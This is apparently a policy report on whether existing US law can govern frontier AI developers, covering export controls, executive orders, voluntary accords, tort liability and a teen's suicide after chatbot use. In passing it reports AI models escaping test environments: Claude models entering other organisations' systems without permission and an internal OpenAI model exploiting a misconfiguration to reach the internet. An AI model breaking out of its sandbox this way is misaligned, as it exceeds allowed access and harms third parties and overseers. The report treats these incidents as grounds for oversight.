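# Whether Existing Law Can Govern Rapid AI Development Led by Technology Founders

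## What counts as new law, and what governing AI requires

AI regulation is the law and official practice that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, the federal part consists almost entirely of law that Congress and the courts made for other purposes, such as export controls, computer crime statutes, consumer protection law and the rules under which an injured person can sue. A few companies, several of them run by their founders, train and release more capable models faster than legislatures pass statutes. Can existing law govern these companies, or is new law needed?

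People disagree about whether existing law can govern AI partly because they use the same words for different things. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), President Donald Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Ten days later, his Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare moves of this kind to the shortcuts programmers take on a deadline. As they see it, a government that relies on laws written for other industries gets a quick result but makes each later fix harder. The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers whether existing powers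 could support a full system for tracking and licensing such models. Its short answer is "no", but most of it covers powers that could support part of such a system, and their value depends on what governing AI requires.

### Frontier models and how they reach their users

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way. Its examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since far surpassed. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, identifies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders among American developers, then adds Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft,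 along with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

Other definitions cover different models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. This excludes narrow systems, however harmful. One example they give is a drug-discovery program that found more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for them. They would leave such programs to more targeted laws. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulators to use. Trump's June order instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one that the director of the National Security Agency places above a threshold on a classified test of cyber capabilities. Outsiders cannot check where that threshold lies. The relative definition is the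 most convenient for description because it requires neither a secret test nor agreement about danger. A statute needs a firmer line, such as the amount of computing used in training or the number of users. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary.

Several later legal arguments depend on how a model is developed and released. In training, software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next word or piece of a word well across an enormous body of text and other data. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. The developer then tests the model, often giving it tools and a simulated computer network, and may use it internally well before releasing it to customers. Developers release models in two main ways. Most leading American developers keep the weights on servers they control and let people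 use the model remotely, through a chatbot or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and get replies. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer can cut off a remote user in minutes but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Export laws are hard to apply to AI models that people use remotely. When someone in Paris questions a model on a server in Virginia, they receive text but the model stays where it is, so it is unclear what, if anything, has crossed the border. Published software generally falls outside the main American export regulations, as the Institute for Law & AI's memorandum explains. A law that takes effect only when a company sells a product would also not cover incidents during testing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other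 organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Five things that go by the name of regulation

A statute is the clearest example of new law. A legislature sets duties for AI developers, as California's has done, and a developer that ignores them breaks the law.

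An agency can also write a new rule under an old statute. The Commerce Department did this when it required licences for exports of advanced chips to China, with the stated aim of limiting Chinese work on AI and supercomputing. The rule binds exporters even though Congress passed no AI act for the purpose.

Courts make law more slowly, by extending old doctrines to new facts. In 1916, without any new statute, New York's highest court held that Buick owed a duty of care to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer and had no contract with the manufacturer. A judge who decides today that a chatbot is a "product", so that its maker is liable for its defects, is also applying an old doctrine in a new way, though the result may astonish the company that loses. An official who applies general export powers to a single AI company, as happened to Anthropic in June, is doing much the same.

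An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. In the June order, Trump told several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before showing it to other trusted partners. That part of the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. When an executive order does compel companies, the power to do so comes from a statute. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on their training runs and safety tests, and the Institute for Law & AI's memorandum traces that requirement to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Trump later rescinded Biden's order without needing a vote in Congress. A president also cannot override state AI laws by executive order, because displacing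 state law with federal law, which lawyers call preemption, generally requires an act of Congress or a rule authorized by one. In December 2025, Trump asked his advisers to draft preemption legislation, which an analysis in the National Law Review interpreted as an admission of this limit.

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI), in which they endorsed internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Trump described the accord as "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it created no legal requirement.

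In this report, a new legal provision is a statute written to govern AI, or a binding rule written for that purpose under a statute. California's statute qualifies, as does an agency rule aimed at AI, even if the statute authorizing it is older. Court decisions that extend general doctrines count as existing law. Executive orders and voluntary commitments count as neither, though an order may direct an agency to work on a rule that would count as new law.

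A measure's legal form can be a poor guide to its force. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. OpenAI released the model more widely in July, once the administration approved. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement licensing in all but name, without authority from Congress. The timing supports that reading, although OpenAI's public statements mention a request and no threat. Legal form still matters to anyone who wants to resist, because a company can contest a formal order, though a court may not be willing to hear the case. If the company has already granted a request, a judge has almost nothing to rule on.

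### In what sense AI is unregulated

Existing law already applies to AI, although people often describe it as "largely unregulated". Someone who uses an AI agent to break into a computer commits the same crime as someone who types the commands by hand, and in the June order Trump told the attorney general to prioritize such cases under the existing statutes on computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud. A company that deceives customers about its chatbot is subject to consumer protection law like any other seller, and a hospital that buys AI software must still follow medical law. The government also had the legal tools to take two leading models off the market within days.

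The narrower claim that no federal statute in the United States sets safety duties for the development of frontier models is much stronger, and as of early December 2026 it is true. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. That same month, the industry's chief executives were calling for rules that neither Trump nor Congress was hurrying to write, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026). On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all still proposals.

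Each signatory to the September accord has now agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Missing every deadline would not by itself violate any federal statute.

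The narrower claim holds only for federal law, only in the United States, and only for the development of AI. Some states have frontier AI statutes, the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a great deal of ordinary law applies to the use of AI. Even where no statute specifically covers AI development, general law might serve the same functions without being labeled AI law. Finding out whether it does requires a list of those functions.

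### Five tasks for any system of governance

Aviation and medicines are useful comparisons because both are dangerous, technically difficult and heavily regulated, and because the public uses them anyway.

| Task | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Officials can learn what a company knows about risks and failures | A drug maker must report a serious, unexpected side effect to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning of it |
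| Setting standards | Somebody with authority decides how safe is safe enough | The maker of an airliner with more than 44 seats must show that a full load of passengers can get out within 90 seconds |
| Preventing harm | Somebody can stop a dangerous product or activity in time | A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has found it safe and effective |
| Compensating victims | Injured people can recover money from those responsible | An airline owes a passenger injured in an accident on an international flight damages up to a fixed sum, even if it took every reasonable care |
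| Keeping official power reviewable | Officials have to justify what they do, and a court can overrule them | A pilot whose licence the Federal Aviation Administration revokes can appeal to a separate safety board and then to a federal court |

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulating frontier models: a process for setting standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make companies comply. These correspond closely to standards, information and prevention. Compensation belongs on the list because prevention sometimes fails. Bommasani and colleagues make that point when they argue for a system of reporting harms after release. They add that officials could use such reports to see where existing powers are enough and where they need new authority.

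The case for reviewable power rests largely on the events of 2026. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, policy advocates asked Trump to release it. Conner imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner", with early access to the newest models before an election, and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has reported this, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the framework is unpublished. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call government by this sort of presidential pressure less transparent, accountable and stable than government by statute or ordinary agency rules.

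A legal instrument can do one task well and another badly. The export controls on Anthropic were quick, which is useful for prevention. But they compensated no one, and the administration lifted them within weeks through informal negotiation, which left the public little to review. A damages suit is slow, but it takes place before a judge and can compensate the person who was harmed. A claim that existing law "works" or "fails" on AI therefore means little unless it is clear which task is meant.

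The tasks also differ in timing. Lawyers call a rule ex ante if it applies before harm occurs and ex post if it applies afterwards. Drug approval and the evacuation test are ex ante, while the airline's duty to pay is ex post. Reports of side effects fall between the two, since they begin after one patient is injured and may prevent injuries to others. An ex post rule can still change conduct in advance, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. That incentive weakens when victims cannot trace the cause of their injury, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

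Anderljung and colleagues want intervention at every stage for frontier models, from development to after release, because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed. This is a good argument against waiting for harm, and also a reason to doubt any single test before release, since testers may not know what to look for. Most of the general American law that applies to AI developers works after the fact, through prosecutions and lawsuits. Export controls are a notable exception, which probably helps explain why the Commerce Department used them in June.

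## The arguments for relying on general law and for passing new law

Almost everyone in this dispute wants AI developers to be bound by law, but people disagree about whether legislators should write rules for AI in particular or rely on general law, meaning the rules on fraud, negligence, discrimination and the like that bind everyone. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) is the fullest scholarly defence of general law. Shorter defences come from two free-market organisations, the Cato Institute and the Foundation for Economic Education. Chisholm wrote *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (2026) for the Foundation in October.

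### The case for general law

The case for relying on general law starts from the principle that law should target harms, whatever technology causes them, which lawyers call technology neutrality. Someone who uses an AI-cloned voice to steal a pensioner's savings commits the same fraud as someone who imitates the voice unaided, and one statute can punish both. Cato's best example is a 2024 notice on AI from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA imposed no new obligations in the notice and only reminded firms that the existing rules still applied. Courts have also punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had invented, relying only on the ordinary standards of professional conduct.

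Dickinson worries that when legislators abandon neutrality, two companies can do nearly the same thing and face different laws. For example, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online companies from many lawsuits over what their users post, but offline businesses get no such protection.

The case for technology-neutral law is most persuasive when people use AI to commit a familiar wrong, and less so when AI poses a danger before anyone has done wrong. If a model could help someone build a weapon but has not yet hurt anyone, officials have little to enforce under a law aimed at harm. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) start from the breadth of AI's risks and consider how law could regulate both the technology itself and its particular uses.

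Defenders of general law also trust courts to extend old doctrines to new machines. Dickinson cites an English case from 1863, in which a barrel fell from a flour dealer's window onto a pedestrian. The pedestrian could not show who had been careless, but the court inferred carelessness because barrels rarely fall out of windows without it. In 2013 a federal court in California let a case proceed against Toyota over a car that had accelerated by itself, although the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise software bug. A neural network is at least as hard to inspect as a car's throttle software, so the same inference could help people injured by AI. Chisholm adds a case from 2024, in which a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own words and held the airline negligent over a refund policy the chatbot had made up.

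These cases show that judges can adapt, but only when someone sues. Agencies can be slower still to work out what their powers cover. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, praises the Federal Communications Commission for ruling that an old statute on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. But it also reports that only 12% of agencies complied with a 2020 executive order that required them to identify their regulatory authority over AI.

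Another premise is that early rules turn mistaken guesses into law. Dickinson takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge a central planner needs is scattered among millions of people, and that some of it does not exist until those people face a choice. Dickinson points out that scientists have studied alcohol for at least a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health. A legislature that guesses about generative AI will probably guess wrong, and repealing a statute is difficult. Agency rules also become outdated, because revising them has become so burdensome that agencies avoid it.

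Dickinson's argument is serious, but it proves less than he wants. He says no one knows whether laws against deceptive political deepfakes do more good than the loss of AI-generated parody does harm. But then no one knows whether leaving deepfakes alone is better, either. His deciding reason is that a bad law is hard to undo. Some harms are also hard to undo, so he would have to show that bad laws are generally worse.

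The last premise is that regulation can protect the large companies it was supposed to restrain, because hiring lawyers and documenting tests costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Chisholm gives the example of American drone rules, which require operators to keep a drone within sight unless they get a waiver. In 2025 regulators proposed a rule to relax that limit, but it has yet to take effect. Amazon and Alphabet can afford to seek approvals more easily than a startup can. Virginia's governor gave a similar reason for vetoing an AI bill in 2025, as the startup lobby group Engine recounts in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*. Dickinson adds that large companies offer regulators their own internal practices as the model for everyone, knowing that rivals will struggle to copy them.

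Legislators can meet part of this objection by exempting smaller firms. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that Bommasani and colleagues describe along with others based on computing power. No ordinary startup spends that much. The cost argument is therefore strong against broad rules for every business that uses AI, but not against a narrow statute for frontier developers. The worry about influence remains, because a law that covers half a dozen companies gives each of them a strong reason to lobby over its wording.

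Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a researcher at Arizona State University, tried to count the "regulatory gaps" in American law, meaning present or future cases in which it fails to deal properly with AI. He searched four academic databases, found 5,240 candidate articles and kept 241, which dated from 1976 to February 2018. He compiled fifty gaps from these and summarized the results in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, published by July 2020.

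| Kind of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: nobody is sure how the law applies | 42% | Whether weapons already in the US arsenal count as autonomous |
| Targeting: a rule covers AI needlessly, or misses it | 26% | Colorado might treat a drunk passenger in a fully autonomous car as a drunk driver |
| Obsolescence: a rule stops working | 20% | California's insurance discount for safe drivers, once cars drive themselves |
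| Novelty: a new problem needs its own response | 12% | Safety approval for a diagnostic program that keeps learning |

Because only 12% of the gaps were novel, Gutierrez concluded that governments could mostly adapt the rules they had. But his sources stop more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, so they don't cover current frontier models. The percentages also give a car insurance discount the same weight as autonomous weapons. And all fifty entries are cases where existing law fits badly. To "adapt" a rule, an agency often has to write a new one for AI, which in this report counts as a new legal provision. His results are good evidence that AI does not require a new system of government, but not that existing law is enough.

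### The case for new law

Supporters of new statutes first argue that officials lack information about AI systems. According to AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?*, many AI systems go on sale in the United States without any standardized evaluation, and regulators often act only after bad press or an audit by outside researchers. This approach can work for a product that millions of people use, but it works poorly for a model that a developer is still testing on its own servers, because journalists and outside auditors cannot examine it there.

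In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), the technology writer Ben Lorica considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and prefers existing law by default. He would still require developers to report serious incidents involving internal models, and he favours giving independent evaluators real access to those models. One of his reasons is an incident in September, when an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards, and the public could learn of the incident because the company chose to describe it.

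Under Chisholm's test, supporters of any ex ante rule must identify a specific danger, explain why existing law cannot deal with it, and propose a remedy no broader than the danger requires. A duty to report incidents like OpenAI's seems to meet this test. The danger is specific, no federal statute requires frontier developers to report it, and reporting imposes little burden. A licence for every large model would be much harder to justify, since its supporters would need to show that officials can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Congress is poorly placed to judge that itself. It cut off funding for its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, and now relies heavily on lobbyists and the executive branch for expertise, as Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* describes.

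Supporters of new law also argue that a system that relies on lawsuits is weaker because some harms are too large or permanent for any payment to put right.

The two camps agree more than one might expect about how poorly old statutes fit AI. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, told the White House in October 2025 that it opposed early AI mandates, but its comments list many old rules that make no sense for AI. Pilots must hold a medical certificate, which a computer cannot obtain, and a car's brakes must work by foot control. General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018, waited 15 months for the regulator to seek public comment, and withdrew the request in 2020 without a decision. ICLE wants agencies to waive or modernize such rules so that companies can deploy AI. Cato likewise concedes that general law may fit badly or that agencies may apply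 it too eagerly, and suggests "sandboxes", in which a regulator suspends some rules for a limited period. Old statutes can also leave a real danger without any rule, a possibility that neither organization discusses at length.

Ramzanali and Lenhart use "regulatory debt" for the government's version of "technical debt", a term for programmers' shortcuts that the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 to justify rewriting a working product. They say regulatory debt is much older than the June export controls, because Congress never set proper rules for the data brokers, cloud companies, search engines and app stores on which AI now depends. In the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech*, Ramzanali says that a privacy law and updates to antitrust law should have passed at least a decade ago.

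Ramzanali and Lenhart conclude that a statute for a few frontier developers may be necessary but would leave most of the problem unaddressed. They want a new expert agency with authority over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. A self-regulatory body for AI, modelled on FINRA, is more popular in the industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one this summer, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of federal securities law under the supervision of a government agency.

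That reply also weakens Cato's example. FINRA could respond to generative AI in 2024 with just a reminder of existing law because Congress had already passed a large body of it. Nobody could send frontier developers a similar reminder about safety in training, because no federal law covers it.

The comparison with software also has a weakness, because a company can rewrite its code whenever its managers agree to pay for the work, while Congress passes major technology statutes rarely and under pressure from lobbyists. A clumsy AI statute would itself become regulatory debt. Dickinson makes a similar point about technology laws that outlive the technology. Ramzanali and Lenhart make a good case that ill-fitting law causes more problems the longer it stays in force, but whether a new statute would fit better depends on who drafts it.

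### Teachout's warning about special rules

The law professor Zephyr Teachout wants more regulation of AI but distrusts the kind that AI companies request. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (26 September 2026), she notes that the companies have asked for immunity from antitrust law, a regulator that deals only with AI, and federal preemption of state law. She argues that each request would release them from rules that already apply. She thinks that the immunity could be worth trillions of dollars and that companies find a new regulator easier to control than an old one.

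Teachout and Dickinson both treat Section 230 as a warning. Teachout says it led a generation of technology investors to expect exceptions from the law. Dickinson concludes that legislators should avoid laws about particular technologies. Teachout would strengthen the old laws and add safety statutes, without trading one for the other. She also wants enforcement spread among state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and whistleblowers, so that a company that has captured one federal agency would still face the other enforcers.

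Her confidence rests largely on how liability affects investment. If a product is likely to injure people, investors expect lawsuits and refuse to fund it, so the company never builds it. Lawsuits did help make cars safer and force drug makers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. The mechanism seems weaker for frontier AI so far, since investors have put large sums into companies whose own leaders warn of catastrophe. Perhaps the investors do not believe the warnings, or perhaps they expect that nobody would be able to collect damages after a catastrophe.

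Her argument is most useful for reading a bill. Two statutes with identical safety duties can have opposite effects on a developer's legal position if one of them also cancels the right to sue, so a reader who counts only the new duties will miss the difference.

### Why governments find the balance hard

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Dickinson's case for general law emphasizes how little governments know early on, while Ramzanali and Lenhart emphasize the expense of acting late, citing social media as an example.

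How long a government can wait and learn before legislating depends partly on how developers release their models. It can wait longer with hosted models than with downloadable ones, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which is sensible for developers as well as legislators.

The speed of AI development makes the dilemma worse. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the Act passed in 2024, so lawmakers had to deal with a different technology from the one they had started with. Courts face the same problem because a judge rules on a model only after a victim has sued, and by then the developer may have replaced it several times. Some regulators have found partial remedies. FDA guidance finalized in December 2024 lets the maker of an AI medical device avoid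 a new review for each planned update by describing the updates and how it will test them in advance. ICLE also recommends that AI rules expire unless lawmakers renew them.

Competition between countries adds another difficulty, because a government that acts alone may lose business. *AI regulation*, a study of competition and regulatory capture, presents a simple model in which a government decides whether to regulate, companies then comply or try to evade the rules, and the government must either tolerate some evasion or extend its rules across borders. Fear of becoming less competitive has already influenced the European Union, which has delayed parts of its AI Act. Csernatoni (2025) warns that this turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and Europe's credibility as a source of international standards.

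*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, argues that a country can put safety duties on frontier developers without giving up much growth, because most of the economic gain from AI will probably come from using it. This is plausible for Britain, which uses far more frontier AI than it builds, but it assumes that developers will keep supplying a country whose rules they dislike. Of the more than 1,000 technology firms surveyed in FII Institute's *Politics Is Local but AI Is Everywhere*, 60% reported delayed access to frontier models. The firms were describing their own experience, and some had an interest in complaining, but if they are even roughly right, rules on developers do disadvantage users.

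### What regulation has done to innovation so far

Critics of AI statutes usually point to Europe, where the evidence is mixed. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, examined six years of data on AI healthcare devices, covering regulatory approvals, patent filings and venture capital. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act was announced, except in data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. The result is reassuring but narrow, because the study measured responses to the Act's announcement rather than to duties in force, and makers of medical devices were already used to heavy regulation.

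Share prices give some support to the claim that regulation favours insiders. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examined how investors reacted when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Companies with a deep presence in the EU and fast-growing AI staff earned higher returns than others, apparently because investors saw experience with European rules as an asset. Company size did not explain the effect.

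Three accounting professors at the University of Illinois found that U.S. state and local AI laws reduced both risk for investors and innovation, according to their business school's summary, Gies Business' *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (2025). Investors faced less risk because each company responded by hiring executives to watch for harm and keep the company out of trouble. The laws reduced innovation largely because they were piecemeal and left companies unsure what they could do. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) reach a similar view in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*. They find that the European evidence on regulation is inconsistent, but the evidence that uncertainty discourages investment is more consistent, especially for smaller firms.

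If uncertainty causes most of the damage, that is a problem for both camps. A patchwork of state statutes creates uncertainty, but so does general law until courts have decided enough cases, and uncertainty was the largest category in Gutierrez's count. A company that does not know whether a judge will call its chatbot a product has the same trouble planning as one that faces an ambiguous statute.

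ICLE cites a 2022 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation that a patchwork of state privacy laws could impose compliance costs of more than $1 trillion on American businesses over ten years, including at least $200 billion on small firms. This is only a rough guide to the cost of AI law, since privacy law applies to nearly every business with customers. In *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems can take over many compliance tasks, which would ease the burden, especially for startups.

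This research supports making rules clear and uniform, but none of it isolates the effect of safety duties on frontier developers, the companies at the centre of the present debate. It therefore does not support a confident forecast of whether a frontier safety statute would slow innovation.

### A worked example

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about a rule because they estimate the chance of an accident differently. Suppose a safety rule costs society 2 units a year and halves the yearly chance of an accident that would cost 100 units. If the chance without the rule is *p*, the rule prevents an expected loss of ½ × *p* × 100, or 50*p*, each year. This is more than the rule costs when *p* is above 4%.

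Suppose one adviser puts the chance at 1% and another at 10%. By the first estimate, the rule saves half a unit a year, which is 1.5 units less than it costs. By the second, it saves 5 units, well above its cost. A minister who trusts both advisers equally would use the average, 5.5%, and adopt the rule. If there were three equally credible advisers, two at 1% and one at 10%, the average would be 4% and the rule would break even, although most of the advisers would consider it a waste of money.

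The other assumptions matter at least as much as the probability.

| Change to the example | The rule pays if the yearly chance exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| The rule also delays useful products, so it costs 4 units a year | 8% |
| Existing law already deters most carelessness, so the rule cuts the chance by only a tenth | 20% |
| The harm is permanent and costs 100 units every year from then on | About 0.2% |

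The third row quantifies the case for general law. If lawsuits and prosecutions already make developers careful, a new rule would prevent less additional harm. The last row quantifies the argument about irreversible harm. If future losses are discounted at 5% a year, losing 100 units every year forever is equivalent to a single loss of about 2,000. With a loss that large, the two advisers no longer need to settle their argument, because 1% and 10% are both far above the threshold.

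Waiting can also have value. ICLE applies the economic idea of "option value": a government that holds off keeps the option of writing a better rule later. Suppose the true chance is either 1% or 10%, each equally likely, and a year's study will reveal which. A permanent rule adopted today brings an expected net gain of 0.75 units a year, or 7.5 over ten years. A government that waits gains nothing in the first year, then adopts the rule only if the chance turns out to be 10%, gaining 3 units in each of the nine remaining years. There is a 50% chance that it will adopt the rule, so its expected gain is 13.5. But waiting comes out ahead only because the rule is assumed to be permanent. If the government can repeal the rule after a year, adopting it at once brings an expected gain of 14.25, slightly more than waiting.

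It also came from the assumption that a year's study would settle the matter. ICLE's model for patient regulation is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress postponed most safety rules for the people on board until there was more flight experience or a serious incident. Meanwhile the Federal Aviation Administration licensed launches and investigated accidents, and operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing. So the government learned while it waited, and the passengers had agreed to the danger. Neither is generally true of frontier AI in the United States, where no federal statute requires developers to report accidents and the people at risk may never have used the product.

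Without reports from developers, a government can learn about the risk only from whether disasters occur, and it learns slowly when they are rare. In the earlier example, the chance of an accident each year is either 1% or 10%. After one year without an accident, the average estimate falls only from 5.5% to about 5.3%, and the rule is still worthwhile. The estimate falls below 4% only after eight consecutive years without an accident. If the true chance is 10%, the probability of an accident during those eight years is 57%. If near misses are five times as common as accidents and developers must report them, a single year with neither brings the estimate just below 4%, while one near miss raises it to about 9%.

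## Lawsuits for damages

With no federal safety statute in place, the Trump administration is counting on lawsuits to keep AI developers careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That liability would come mostly from tort law, the rules under which an injured person can sue for compensation. Judges made most of these rules, state by state, and they already cover AI developers because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. An injured person can sue without waiting for an official to act. A court can order a losing defendant to pay, and before trial it can make a company hand over documents that regulators may never have seen.

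### What an injured person has to prove

The usual claim is negligence, meaning carelessness that injures someone. The plaintiff (the person suing) has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind that courts compensate.

Courts seldom doubt that a company owes a duty of care when its own conduct causes physical harm. The duty becomes doubtful when someone else's decision intervenes, for example when a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) compares this to lawsuits against gun makers over mass shootings, which states have treated very differently. Courts usually excuse a defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable. Many frontier developers have weakened that defence by publicly acknowledging that people could seriously misuse their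 models.

To prove breach, a plaintiff usually has to identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken. Ignoring a safety statute or a common industry practice is strong evidence of carelessness, but AI has few such statutes and its industry practices are still forming. The technology's opacity may matter less than people expect, because a court can infer fault from the accident itself, as in the case of the falling barrel. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. The inference works there because everyone knows what careful driving looks like, but nobody has an equally clear idea of how a careful chatbot conducts a conversation that lasts for months.

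Causation is often harder to prove. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Several companies may also share responsibility if one trained the model, another customized it and a third sold it. In most states, the plaintiff can then collect full damages from any one of those companies, which can seek the others' shares from them, as Gabriel Weil, now a law professor at the University of Houston, explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

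Courts award damages for bodily injury and broken property, but not for the harm of political disinformation misleading an electorate. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. No court would make Meta pay for its part in the harm.

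A plaintiff who succeeds at every step receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the injury. A court can add punitive damages to punish the defendant, but normally only if the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly.

Besides negligence, a claim can rest on product liability, which concerns a defect in the thing sold, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning. Lawyers often call product liability "strict", meaning that the maker pays even if it took reasonable care, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture whose strictness varies by state. True strict liability applies to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a town.

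| Ground | What the plaintiff must show | Main obstacle in an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant's carelessness caused the injury | Nobody has settled what a careful developer does |
| Product liability | A defect in the design or the warnings caused the injury | Courts disagree about whether software is a product |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity caused the injury, however careful the defendant was | Judges seldom add to the list of such activities |

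Judges decide whether an activity should carry strict liability by considering how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Frontier development is rare and possibly very risky, which favours strict liability. But Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it if they see AI as socially useful. Courts also tend not to apply strict liability to dangerous objects that have left the maker's control. This would help developers that publish their model weights more than those that keep a model on their own servers.

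Tort law does have one advantage over rules that start when a company sells something. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe researchers who prompt an unreleased model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The owners could sue for negligence although the developer had sold nothing. (Victims of computer intrusion may have separate claims under statutes on hacking.)

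### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first detailed American ruling on these questions came from a case about a chatbot companion. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, in April 2023. He became attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed a similar model at Google and left in 2021, after Google declined to release it. In August 2024 Google licensed their startup's model in a $2.7 billion deal and hired them back.

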